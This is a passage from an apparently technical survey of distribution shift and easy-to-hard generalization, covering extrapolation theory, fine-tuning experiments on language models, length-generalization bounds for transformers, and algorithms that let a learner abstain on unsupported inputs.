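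Matching representations can fail even when the source and target have the same distribution of answers. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the source is uniform between −1 and 0, the target is uniform between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere. A representation adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones, so both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs −0.25 and 1.75 both become 0.75, but the correct answer is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The same conflict occurs at every point, so the source and target errors of any rule that uses this representation add up to 100%. Half of the answers are 1 in both source and target, so the theorem's lower limit is zero.

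Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four source-target pairs drawn from three sets of digit images. Target accuracy rose quickly during the first ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. The frequency of each digit differed among the three sets, so the decline fits the theorem. It could also have come from the kind of mismatch in the last example, which the theorem does not cover.

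### Overlap between steps

Instead of dropping length, a developer can divide long problems into steps and ask whether training covered the steps. Suppose each step of an eight-step problem resembles steps in the training problems, and the model gets 0.5% of such steps wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the earlier formula 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ gives an error rate on eight-step problems of

1 − 0.995⁸ = 3.9%

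Whether mistakes at different steps are independent matters little here, because the chance of at least one mistake cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step, which is 8 × 0.5% = 4%. The important assumption is that the 0.5% error rate also applies to the steps in long problems.

That assumption fails when late steps start from states that short problems never produce. In the folding problem, problems with up to four folds only require the model to double 1, 2, 4 and 8. The fifth fold requires doubling 16, and the eighth requires doubling 128. In the target, 10 of the 36 steps come after a problem's fourth fold, so 28% of steps are unsupported, compared with 50% of problems. But every long problem contains at least one unsupported step.

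A developer can fill this gap without labeling any long problems. "How many layers does a stack of 64 sheets have after one fold?" is as easy to label as any other one-step problem. Adding such questions for stacks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 sheets would cover every doubling in the target.

Representing a problem as a list of doublings can also leave out something important. The eighth step of a long problem comes after seven others, so a model that can track only four intermediate results will fail even if it can double 128 correctly. For the points on a circle, the number of new regions at each step depends on how many points are already there. A representation that includes only the current number of regions would therefore suggest doubling, which is wrong from the fifth step on.

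### New combinations of familiar parts

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that rewrites an unsupported input as a new combination of supported parts. It represents an input x by a training input x′, called an anchor, and the difference Δ = x − x′. The model learns to predict the answer for one training input from another and the difference between them. For a new input, the method picks an anchor whose difference from that input is close to one that occurred in training.

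With training lengths from 1 to 4, the differences range from −3 to 3. A seven-step problem is then a four-step anchor plus three steps. Training contained four-step problems and differences of three steps, but not that combination. An eight-step problem would need a difference of at least four, so it remains unsupported. The unsupported share falls from 1/2 to 1/8 if the model can handle new combinations.

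For that, Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the correct answer is a sum of a few products, each multiplying a function of Δ by a function of x′. They call this structure bilinear. Layers of folded paper need only one product, because 2^(Δ + x′) = 2^Δ · 2^x′. Three training answers then determine the answer for seven folds:

| | Anchor: 1 fold | Anchor: 4 folds |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0 folds | 2 | 16 |
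| Add 3 folds | 16 | 16 × 16 / 2 = 128 |

The answer 128 is correct for the folded paper, but the circle has 99 regions after seven steps. The first three entries are the same for both, so we cannot tell from the training labels whether a single product is enough. Assuming that it is enough means assuming that the problem behaves like the paper and not the circle, just as assuming an exponential formula would.

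Under the bilinear assumption, Netanyahu and colleagues prove that for squared loss, a small enough training risk limits the test risk to at most

κ² · (1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) · training risk

Here κ measures how well the training pairs cover the parts of the new combinations, M bounds the size of the correct answers, and σ is small if the functions in the products vary too little in training to be told apart. The factor can be large, but it is finite even though the new inputs lie outside the support of the training data.

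In tests on simple numerical functions, the method extrapolated well on periodic functions but much less well on polynomials. It stayed accurate up to about one training-range width beyond the data, as expected from the argument about differences. Netanyahu and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots, with goals, objects or weights outside the training range. The table shows the average errors in these robot tests. "Pairs only" is an ordinary network that receives the anchor and the difference but does not have to combine them through products.

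| Task | Linear model | Neural network | Pairs only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to grasp an object | 0.143 | 0.118 | 0.112 | 0.018 |
| Reach a goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Push an object to a goal | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.020 |
| Strike a ball of unfamiliar mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.149 |
| Move a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.409 | 0.147 |

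Pairing inputs with anchors did little by itself, so most of the gain came from the bilinear structure. A linear model did just as well at reaching a goal. Differences in these tasks also have a natural meaning, such as the distance between two positions. Netanyahu and colleagues say a main limitation is that the method needs a representation in which differences are meaningful, and a reasoning problem written in words doesn't come with one.

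### What a developer can check without labels for hard problems

A classifier trained to tell source problems from target problems can test for strict overlap in any set of features. D'Amour and colleagues show that if the density ratio stays between 1/W and W, the classifier's accuracy on an equal mixture of the two can't exceed W/(W + 1). An accuracy of 97% on new problems would rule out W = 9, which allows at most 90%.

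Low classifier accuracy does not prove overlap. In the k-step example, the best classifier assigns short problems to the source and long ones to the target, and is right 75% of the time. Half of the target is unsupported in this example, but a classifier could be equally accurate under strict overlap with W = 3. The developer also has to check whether the classifier is certain about some group of target problems, as it would be about the long ones.

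If the features overlap, the developer can check whether a second model can predict the number of steps from them. If it can't, the features overlap because the representation discards length, which mixes long problems with short ones. The test can't show whether the lost information matters for the answers.

Training several representations that fit the source equally well can sometimes reveal that one has dropped a feature needed on the target. In the square, the rules based on the vertical and horizontal coordinates disagree on every target point, so at least one of them must be wrong on at least half of those points. The disagreement doesn't show which rule is right. Agreement would be weak evidence that no needed feature is missing, since all the representations may have dropped the same one.

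Partial knowledge of the correct answers also helps. Someone who knows only that five or more folds give more than 16 layers can reject a model that never outputs a number above 16.

If the model writes out its steps, people may be able to check single steps of a long problem even when they can't solve the whole problem. Suppose they check 1,000 random steps from the model's work on long problems, which have five to eight steps, and find 5 mistakes. These problems average 6.5 steps, so the model makes about 6.5 × 0.005 = 0.0325 mistakes per problem. At most about 3.25% of long problems then contain a mistake, and the target risk is at most about 1% + 1/2 × 3.25% = 2.6%. With sampling error included at 95% confidence, this limit rises to about 4.8%.

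The checked steps come from the long problems themselves, so this calculation doesn't require overlap or independent mistakes. It does require that the final answer follows from the written steps, and that a checker can recognize every mistake from a single step. A checker can easily verify that 64 doubled is 128. But in the restaurant bill problem, which has to be worked backwards, the model may do each calculation correctly and still undo the discounts and the tax in the wrong order, so the checker also has to judge whether each step was the right one to take.

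## What experiments on language models show

Language models fine-tuned on easy problems often solve hard ones too, although the worst-case bound allows them to get every unsupported problem wrong. These successes don't refute the bound, because the hard problems may have been supported by pretraining. Before fine-tuning, a model is pretrained on a huge collection of text, which may contain hard problems with their solutions.

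### Pretraining as hidden support

Suppose fine-tuning a model on problems with one to four steps raises its accuracy on problems with five to eight steps from 60% to 85%. These scores are consistent with two explanations. The short problems may have taught the model a method that also works on long ones. Or the model may have learned the method in pretraining, and fine-tuning only elicited it by teaching the model to write out its steps and give the answer in the expected form.

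In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct. The table shows the test accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams.

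| Benchmark | Before training | After 10% of the training questions | After all training questions | After the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training on the test questions was hardly better than training on other questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks no longer measure generalization well. The results also suggest elicitation, meaning that training brought out knowledge the model already had. Using just a tenth of the HeadQA training questions raised the score by 21 points, and a reward for correct answers seems unlikely to teach that much medicine. The researchers rule out leaked test questions because training clearly improved the scores, but elicitation would produce the same improvement.

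*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports similar results from on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model provides the training signal. Training only on grade-school word problems and training only on very advanced mathematics produced average scores less than two points apart. Training on a mixture of difficulties generally worked better than either. The teacher may know how to solve hard problems, so it is another possible source of hidden support.

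### The 2024 findings

Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems in the same field as models trained on hard data. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily do well on harder ones, but that a reward model trained on easy problems could do well at scoring other models' solutions to harder ones. By contrast, Kordi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning worked better on only the hardest examples than on all of them. All three studies used pretrained models, so the caveat about hidden support applies to each.

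### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Kordi and colleagues used their Rasch difficulty estimates to sort the questions in six datasets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and measured the change in accuracy on the other groups.

The gains were largest for groups close in difficulty to the training group and shrank as the gap widened. Some models were less accurate on distant groups than they were without fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, training on the easiest group helped on neighbouring groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the sixth group on. Gains on ARC, a set of school science questions, were close to zero everywhere. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately on other groups, while the Llama models mostly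 did not. Groups in the smallest dataset, which has 756 questions, are small enough that one question changes a group's score by 1.3 points.

Rasch difficulty was only weakly related to step counts in MATH and to school grades in MMLU-Pro and ARC, so a model trained on the easiest group had seen most of the lengths or grades in the hardest one. Missing lengths or grades can't explain much of its failure on the hardest group. Wrong answer keys may explain some of it. If the recorded answer is wrong, good models that answer correctly get no credit, and the question looks very hard.

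Chen and colleagues instead used another language model to sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic rule (Level 1) to reasoning from first principles (Level 5). They then trained models on one level at a time with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on Level 5 test problems.

| Training problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 | 32.5% | 50.0% |
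| Level 2 | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The paper concludes that models trained on easier data fail to generalize to harder problems. The 3B results don't fit this conclusion well, because Level 1 training raised the score by 10 points and Level 3 training was almost as good as Level 5 training. But every score is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 test problems per level. The 10-point gain would then be four problems, and the highest and lowest scores in the 7B column would differ by three. The researchers also used this test set to choose which version of each model to keep, which makes the trained models look better than they are.

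An earlier experiment in the same paper seems to have used 200 problems per level. Training on Level 1 lowered the 3B model's accuracy on Level 5 from 43.5% to 41% and left the 7B model's at 52%, which supports the paper's conclusion. However, even training the 3B model on the same Level 5 problems it was tested on raised its accuracy by only three points, so easier training had little improvement to match.

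### Planning problems and cube puzzles

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose hard cases use the same procedure as the easy ones. The model reads a list of tasks and has to find the shortest possible time to finish them all. To mow a lawn, for example, you get out the mower (5 minutes), check the fuel (5) and the parts (15), start the mower (5) and mow (60). The two checks can happen at the same time, so the answer is 85 minutes.

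The researchers measured complexity by adding up the tasks and the links between them. They trained Qwen models on 802 problems with a complexity of at most 14, then tested them on problems above that limit as well. They compared four methods:

- **Plain fine-tuning** used only the question and the final answer.
- **Distillation** used written reasoning from a larger model with 32 billion parameters.
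- **Self-training** used the model's own reasoning whenever it led to the correct answer.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded correct answers in the required format.

All the methods except plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on the harder problems, and reinforcement learning did best. All the models were still less accurate on complex problems than on simple ones.

The same models had much more trouble when the problems were presented differently but were no harder. Lin and colleagues also wrote each problem as a graph and as computer code, with the same tasks and times. Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve accuracy on the versions in ordinary language. A small model trained only on graphs added up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn. Training on graphs did help when the model then trained on ordinary language, reaching 78% accuracy on ordinary-language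 problems, compared with 70% for the same number of training steps on ordinary language alone.

In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a pretrained 3B model learned to solve Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns, and could then solve some scrambled with four or five. Only part of each deeper puzzle was new, because after one correct move, a cube scrambled with four turns needs at most three more, and the model had trained on such positions.

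### Why the results differ

Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared it with no fine-tuning. These comparisons can give very different results, as the Level 5 scores above show. For both model sizes, training on Level 3 came within 2.5 points of training on Level 5. Compared with no fine-tuning, however, it raised the 3B model's score by 22.5 points and did not raise the 7B model's score at all.

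The studies also differ in what counts as "hard". In the planning study, a hard problem takes more steps of the same procedure than an easy one, so a model that has learned the procedure can keep applying it. Under the Rasch model, a hard question is any question that most models get wrong, perhaps because it contains a trap or needs an obscure fact. Practice on easy questions gives a model little help with traps or obscure facts.

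The training method also has a large effect. On GSM8K, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions and answers alone reduced the 7B model's accuracy from 88% to 20%. Accuracy was 75% when the training data included written reasoning and 92% with reinforcement learning. A model that learns to answer immediately probably stops writing out the steps it needs. This may be why plain fine-tuning was the exception in the planning study. Skipping those steps would also hurt a model on hard problems that pretraining had covered.

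### Models with known training data

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly which problems it has seen. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained such models on arithmetic with positive single-digit numbers, then tested them on problems with zero. The models used the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, and did not generalize to zero. Sums like 3 + 0 are among the easiest in arithmetic, so the models failed because their training data had no problems with zero, not because the problems were hard.

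The experiment also varied pretraining. Models that had first learned from ordinary text still failed on zero when their later training left out examples with it. But they needed only about half as many examples with zero as models without pretraining to reach the same accuracy.

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained small models on problems of a single length and structure. The models were nearly perfect on new problems of that kind but failed on others. Changing the structure, such as by increasing depth, hurt performance more than changing the length. Training the models to write out their reasoning almost always helped, as it did in the planning study.

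### How long the training examples must be

Length generalization is success on inputs longer than any in training. Most of the theory concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), using a larger model or more training examples often makes no decisive difference. Earlier theorems showed that some tasks become learnable once the training examples are long enough, but did not give the required length.

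Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first numerical answers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their main idea is that a short input can sometimes stand in for a long one. For example, if the correct output depends only on the proportion of ones in a string, it is the same for an 800-digit string with 60% ones as for a ten-digit string with six ones. A model whose output also depends only on this proportion will be right on long strings if it is right on all short ones.

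They proved this for transformers with a single layer. If the model and the correct rule both have this form and differ by at most ε on every input up to length N, they differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε on inputs of any length. A sufficient N is of order

max(2^(p/γ), L² · Δ⁷ · S⁶ · τ² / ε²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p is the number of bits of precision in the calculations.
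- γ is the smallest gap between the scores that determine how much attention each part of the input gets.
- L measures the size of the model's weights.
- Δ is the period after which the model's information about position repeats.
- S is the number of different tokens, the symbols or words that make up the input.
- τ is how far back the model can use relative position.

Halving the allowed error makes the second expression four times as large, and doubling the number of tokens makes it 64 times as large. With 16 bits of precision, the first expression is 65,536 if γ is 1 and more than 4 billion if γ is 1/2. Izzo and colleagues think much shorter training inputs can be enough in practice. In their tests with small transformers, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and at a lower value when the training inputs had been longer.

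Like the bound for polynomials, this bound applies to a class of rules. No two rules in the class can agree on every input up to length N and then differ on longer ones, as the counts for paper and circle do after four steps. But the bound on the average error also requires long inputs to have similar tokens to short ones. Izzo and colleagues point out that if short and long inputs share no tokens, no training length is enough. For the k-step problems, this would happen if currencies appeared only in problems with more than four steps.

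### Fewer examples or longer ones

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied how the length of training examples trades off against their number. They analysed transformers that round every calculation to a fixed set of values and have no information about position. Such a model works like a machine that moves through states and never returns to an earlier one. If any difference between the model and the correct rule can be revealed within C moves, then a model that is right on every string up to length C is right on all strings.

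In practice, the model sees only a random sample of strings. For strings of up to K letters from an alphabet of s letters, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy on longer strings is

N₀ / Pr(at least C successes in K tries, each with chance 1/s)

where N₀ depends on the required accuracy and on the sizes of the model and the rule. The table shows the result for two letters and C = 10.

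| Training length K | Examples needed | Total letters, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 10 | 1,024 · N₀ | 10,240 · N₀ |
| 12 | 52 · N₀ | 622 · N₀ |
| 15 | 6.6 · N₀ | 99 · N₀ |
| 20 | 1.7 · N₀ | 34 · N₀ |
| 30 | 1.02 · N₀ | 31 · N₀ |

Going from 10 to 20 letters reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 600, but going from 20 to 30 makes little difference. As a rough guide, training strings should have about s · C letters.

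One of the paper's test tasks shows why. The model has to detect whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. A model that always answers "no" is wrong only on strings that contain all 15, so strings of fewer than 15 letters can't distinguish "always no" from the correct rule. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, a string of 30 letters about 9% of the time, and a string of 50 letters about 60% of the time.

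Henry and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and two others, then tested them on strings five times as long as the training strings. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed. More complex rules required more and longer training strings, while the size of the trained model mattered relatively little. The analysis included only models that fitted their training data perfectly.

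These results don't give a usable training length for a real language model. One of the two formulas for C raises the number of possible values to a power that depends on the width of an attention head, one of the parallel units each layer uses to draw on earlier input. For 16-bit numbers and a typical head width of 64, this term is more than 10³⁰⁰. Henry and colleagues say that their theory predicts how the requirements grow but does not yet give realistic numbers. They also cite a proof that, for a broader class of transformers, no program can calculate a sufficient length from the model's complexity, because the required length grows too fast.

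The theory suggests checking whether the k-step problems require anything new after the fourth step. If every step uses the same operation on familiar inputs, four steps may be enough. If the correct method changes at the sixth step, the training data need problems with at least six steps, and preferably more, so that the change appears in many of them.

### Separating missing overlap from difficulty

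A drop in accuracy on hard problems doesn't show that a lack of overlap caused it. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) measures the generalization gap in deductive reasoning as accuracy at the difficulty levels used in training minus accuracy at harder levels. But the models were already much less accurate at the harder levels before training, so the gap also reflects how hard the problems are.

To separate the two, an experimenter can train a second model on problems of every length, with the same total amount of text, and test both models on the same new problems. Suppose the results are as follows:

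| Training lengths | Error at four steps | Error at eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2% | 60% |
| 1 to 8 | 2% | 12% |

Eight-step problems are harder even for the model that trained on them, which accounts for 10 points of the increase. The other 48 points come from the lengths missing from training. The experiment should also include easy problems that training left out, as the test with zero did. If the model fails on those too, difficulty can't be the reason for those failures.

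Detecting small differences also takes far more test problems than some of these studies used. With 40 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes about 1,600 problems for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones.

If the model is pretrained, the experimenter also needs to measure its accuracy before fine-tuning and the accuracy of a copy fine-tuned on an unrelated easy task with the same answer format. If that copy improves just as much on long problems, the model learned nothing specific to them from the short problems.

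The test problems should also be ones that pretraining is unlikely to have covered. Kordi and colleagues say this would require questions collected after every model in the study was pretrained. Another option is to invent new rules. Chen and colleagues rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false rule, such as adding before multiplying, and told the model to follow it. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 75% to 41%. Three reviewers who checked a sample judged about 95% of the problems solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But the model often went back to the familiar rule it had learned in pretraining, so the drop reflects the conflict between the two rules as well as the unfamiliarity of the new one.

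An operation with a made-up name would avoid that conflict. The experimenter could fine-tune the model on problems that use the operation one to four times, then test it on problems that use the operation five to eight times. Pretraining may still have taught the model to apply any stated rule as many times as a problem requires, and only training from scratch can exclude that possibility.

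## Detecting unsupported problems and abstaining

A developer who can't tell whether a model solves long problems can let it decline them. The two-rules argument applies only to learners that must always answer, so a system that can abstain can be guaranteed to give few wrong answers even without labels for long problems. But some people will get no answer, and the system has to detect which problems to decline.

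### Few wrong answers on the target, few refusals on the source

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced PQ learning, in which the learner receives labeled problems from P and unlabeled problems from Q. It returns a model f and a set of problems that f may answer, and the system declines all others. With high probability, these two shares must add up to at most ε:

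- the share of source problems that the system declines
- the share of target problems that the system answers incorrectly

A system can reduce the share of source problems it declines to zero by answering everything, or the share of target problems it answers incorrectly to zero by declining everything. In the k-step example, a system can keep both shares low by answering only problems with up to four steps. It then declines no source problems and answers 1% of target problems incorrectly. It also declines half of the target problems, which the definition allows.

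The share of wrong answers includes declined problems in its denominator, so a system that declines 99% of target problems and gets the other 1% wrong has a share of only 1%. A developer should therefore also report the error rate among answered problems, which is 2% in the k-step example.

### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an algorithm called Rejectron achieves PQ learning for yes-or-no questions, for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension that contains the correct rule. With n labeled source problems and n unlabeled target problems, it works as follows:

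1. Fit a model f to the source labels.
2. Among all rules g in the class, find the one with the highest score. The score is the share of the target sample on which g disagrees with f, ignoring problems already declined, minus n + 1 times the share of the source sample on which they disagree.
3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, decline every problem on which f and g disagree, now and in future, and return to step 2.

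The penalty for a single disagreement on the source sample is (n + 1)/n, which is larger than the gain from disagreeing on the whole target sample. The chosen rule therefore agrees with f on every training problem.

In the paper and circle example, suppose the question is whether the count is even. Both counts are even up to four steps. After that, the number of layers stays even, but the number of regions is odd at five, six, seven and eight steps. If f always answers "even" and the class also contains the circle's rule, f and that rule agree on the whole source sample and disagree on about half of the target sample. Rejectron declines all problems with more than four steps, finds no further disagreement and stops.

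The algorithm can't stop while f gets many of the answered target problems wrong. The correct rule fits the source labels as well as f does, so it is always one of the candidates, and it would score above ε if f's mistakes on answered problems made up more than a share ε of the target sample. In each round, the system declines more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The system never declines a problem from the source sample, so with so few rounds and a class of limited complexity, it is unlikely to decline many new source problems.

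Rejectron declines long problems only because two plausible rules disagree on them. If the class contained only the rule for paper, the algorithm would answer every long problem. These answers would all be right for paper and wrong for the circle, so the guarantee requires the class to contain the correct rule.

For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system declines at most a share e of the source and answers at most 2e of the target incorrectly, where

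e = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

For d = 10 and 95% confidence, a million problems from each distribution give limits of 3.4% and 6.8%. With 10,000 from each, the limits are 29% and 57%. Halving these limits takes about four times as much data, while ordinary learning without a shift needs only about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate for every class.

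The proof also requires that some rule in the class makes no mistakes. If the developer knows only that some rule errs on at most 2% of the source and 2% of the target, no algorithm can guarantee that both shares stay below √(0.02/8), or 5%.

### Why nobody can promise few refusals on the target

No learner can guarantee a low refusal rate on the target, though that would be more useful than a low refusal rate on the source. The question about even counts shows why. Let s be the share of the target that consists of long problems the system answers. By the two-rules argument, the system's error rates for paper and for the circle add up to at least s. To keep wrong answers at or below 1% of the target in both cases, s can be at most 2%, so the system has to decline at least 48% of the problems people submit.

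Goldwasser and colleagues give two upper limits on refusals. The first is the source refusal rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the sum of max(Q(x) − P(x), 0) over all x. The second applies to target problems whose importance weight is at most W, where refusals make up at most W times the source refusal rate. The table applies both limits to a system that refuses 1% of source problems, with every unsupported problem counted as refused.

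| Problems in use | Total variation distance | Limit from the distance | Limit from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps only | 75% | 76% | 4% |
| One to eight steps, equally often | 50% | 51% | 50.5% |
| Five to eight steps only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows that the distance can be large even when overlap holds. Training contains many four-step problems, so a system that rarely declines them in training will rarely decline them in use. In the last row, the system may decline every problem.

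A system can also refuse to classify some groups of people more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks such as guessing gender from photographs, because a system trained on light-skinned faces might decline to classify most dark-skinned ones. They recommend collecting more varied data instead, even if it costs more.

### Abstaining at a fixed cost

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a loss to abstentions instead of limiting how often the system abstains on the source distribution. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and a right answer has a loss of 0. If a person takes over whenever the system abstains, c reflects the cost of that person's time.

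Their algorithm first fits a model to the source labels. It then chooses the probability of declining each target problem to minimize the average loss under the worst rule in the class that fits those labels perfectly. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on short problems. If it answers everything, all its answers to long problems are wrong under the worst rule, and the average loss is 0.5. With a loss of c = 0.1 for each declined problem, declining the long problems reduces the average to 0.05.

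The algorithm may answer a problem even when the correct answer is uncertain. Suppose there are 1,000 target problems, and for each one some rule disagrees with the model on that problem alone. None of the 1,000 answers is certain, but whichever rule is correct, the model makes at most one mistake. Answering everything therefore gives an average loss of at most 0.001, while declining everything gives a loss of 0.1. The circle's rule, by contrast, disagrees with the model on all the long problems.

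For yes-or-no questions, the expected average cost is at most

c · (total variation distance) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

With c = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 for the k-step example. The estimation error is much smaller than in PQ learning because the algorithm only has to keep the loss on the target low and doesn't have to separately limit refusals on the source.

Kalai and Kanade also prove a version that distinguishes rare problems from absent ones. For any number m ≥ 1, they replace the distance in the formula with the sum of max(Q(x) − m · P(x), 0) and multiply the estimation term by m. If 1% of training problems are long, setting m = 50 makes the sum zero, and the bound is 0.0025 with 10 million problems from each distribution. If long problems are absent from training, multiplying P by m leaves their probability at zero, and the bound never falls below 0.05.

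### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, studied a simpler decision. The learner uses the unlabeled target sample to decide whether to reject the target as a whole or return a model with low target error. If P and Q are identical, it must accept with high probability. In the k-step example, rejection would leave even the one-step problems unanswered.

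One of their tests compares moments, which are averages of products of features. If the source and target moments differ noticeably, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials with a small average squared gap on the source. The squared gap is a polynomial, so if the moments match, its average is also small on the target. In the k-step example, the average length is 2.5 in the source and 4.5 in the target, so the test rejects.

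Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that the moment-matching test can reject even when source and target differ by much less than the error the developer will accept, because a few extreme inputs can change a high moment. They therefore require only that the average square of any low-degree polynomial is not much larger on the target than on the source. If some polynomial violates this, the algorithm declines the inputs where the polynomial's square is largest and checks again.

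For problems that take k steps, one such polynomial is k − 2.5. Its square averages 1.25 on the source and 9.25 on the target. The square is at most 2.25 for short problems and at least 6.25 for long ones, so a learner that abstains above a cutoff between these values declines all the long problems and none of the short ones. The same method yields both PQ learners and learners that accept a whole test set despite a small shift. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) pursues the related goal of accepting whenever a shift does no harm, even if it is large.

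### How much computation abstention takes

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, which can take exponential time even for simple classes of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that a weaker procedure, reliable learning, is enough. Reliable learning almost completely avoids one type of mistake, such as false positives, while keeping the other type as rare as possible. The paper proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning when P and Q can be any distributions. PQ learning still seems too hard to do efficiently for rules of the form "yes if features 1, 4 and 7 are all present", because an efficient PQ learner for these rules would solve a problem that has been open for decades in the theory of ordinary learning.

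Accepting or rejecting the whole target looks easier than deciding about each problem. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that it isn't, if the method has to work for every source distribution. They turn any efficient whole-set learner into a PQ learner:

1. Run the whole-set learner. If it accepts, use its model and decline nothing.
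2. If it rejects, it has told a target sample apart from a source sample. From this, construct a weak test that does slightly better than chance at telling where a single problem came from.
3. Use such tests to split the problems into regions, and run the learner again within each region.
4. Stop splitting a region when the learner accepts it, or when nearly all of its problems come from only one of the two distributions. Decline the regions that belong almost entirely to the target.

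This equivalence gives the first evidence that whole-set testing is also intractable for linear separators, which divide inputs by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. Klivans and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the target. The learner can then learn linear separators efficiently for any source and target.

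The other way is to assume a particular source distribution, such as a normal distribution or independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time. Goel and colleagues obtained their efficient algorithms this way. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extended whole-set testing to neural networks that predict numbers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) made PQ learning much faster for several classes. For a rule on d features that outputs "yes" when any of s conditions is met, the time fell from roughly d^√s to roughly d^(log² s). The paper's filter also uses the fitted model's answers when comparing source and target.

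When no rule is perfect, allowing more refusals lowers their limit on target errors. Suppose the best joint rule has an error rate of 1% on the source, and no rule does better there. If the system may decline up to 10% of source problems, this imperfection adds (1% + 1%)/10% = 20 percentage points to the limit. If it may decline up to 20%, the increase is 10 points.

Word problems are not normally distributed and their features are not independent, so none of these running times applies directly to a reasoning model.

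### Stopping partway through a task

A system could work on a long problem until its training no longer determines the next step, instead of declining the problem at the start. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) develops SeqRejectron, a version of Rejectron for this. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in a new one. For example, public dashcam footage shows the road as a driver saw it but not the steering commands.

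The learner keeps every policy that matches the expert's actions in training. It picks one to follow and a few others as validators. At each step, it continues only if every validator would take the same action as the policy it is following. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the new environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

Few validators are needed, however many steps the task has. Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random and treats one as the expert and the other 19 as validators. By symmetry, the chance that the expert departs from the followed policy before all 19 validators do is at most 1/20. The validators therefore stop the system in time in at least 95% of cases. A theorem from game theory extends this result from a random policy to every policy that fits the training data. If the total loss from mistakes has a fixed limit,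 the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of steps. Applying Rejectron separately to every step would require an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of steps.

In the folding example, a system that doubles at each step and uses the circle's rule as a validator would reach 16 after four steps and stop. A person could then continue from 16 instead of starting again.

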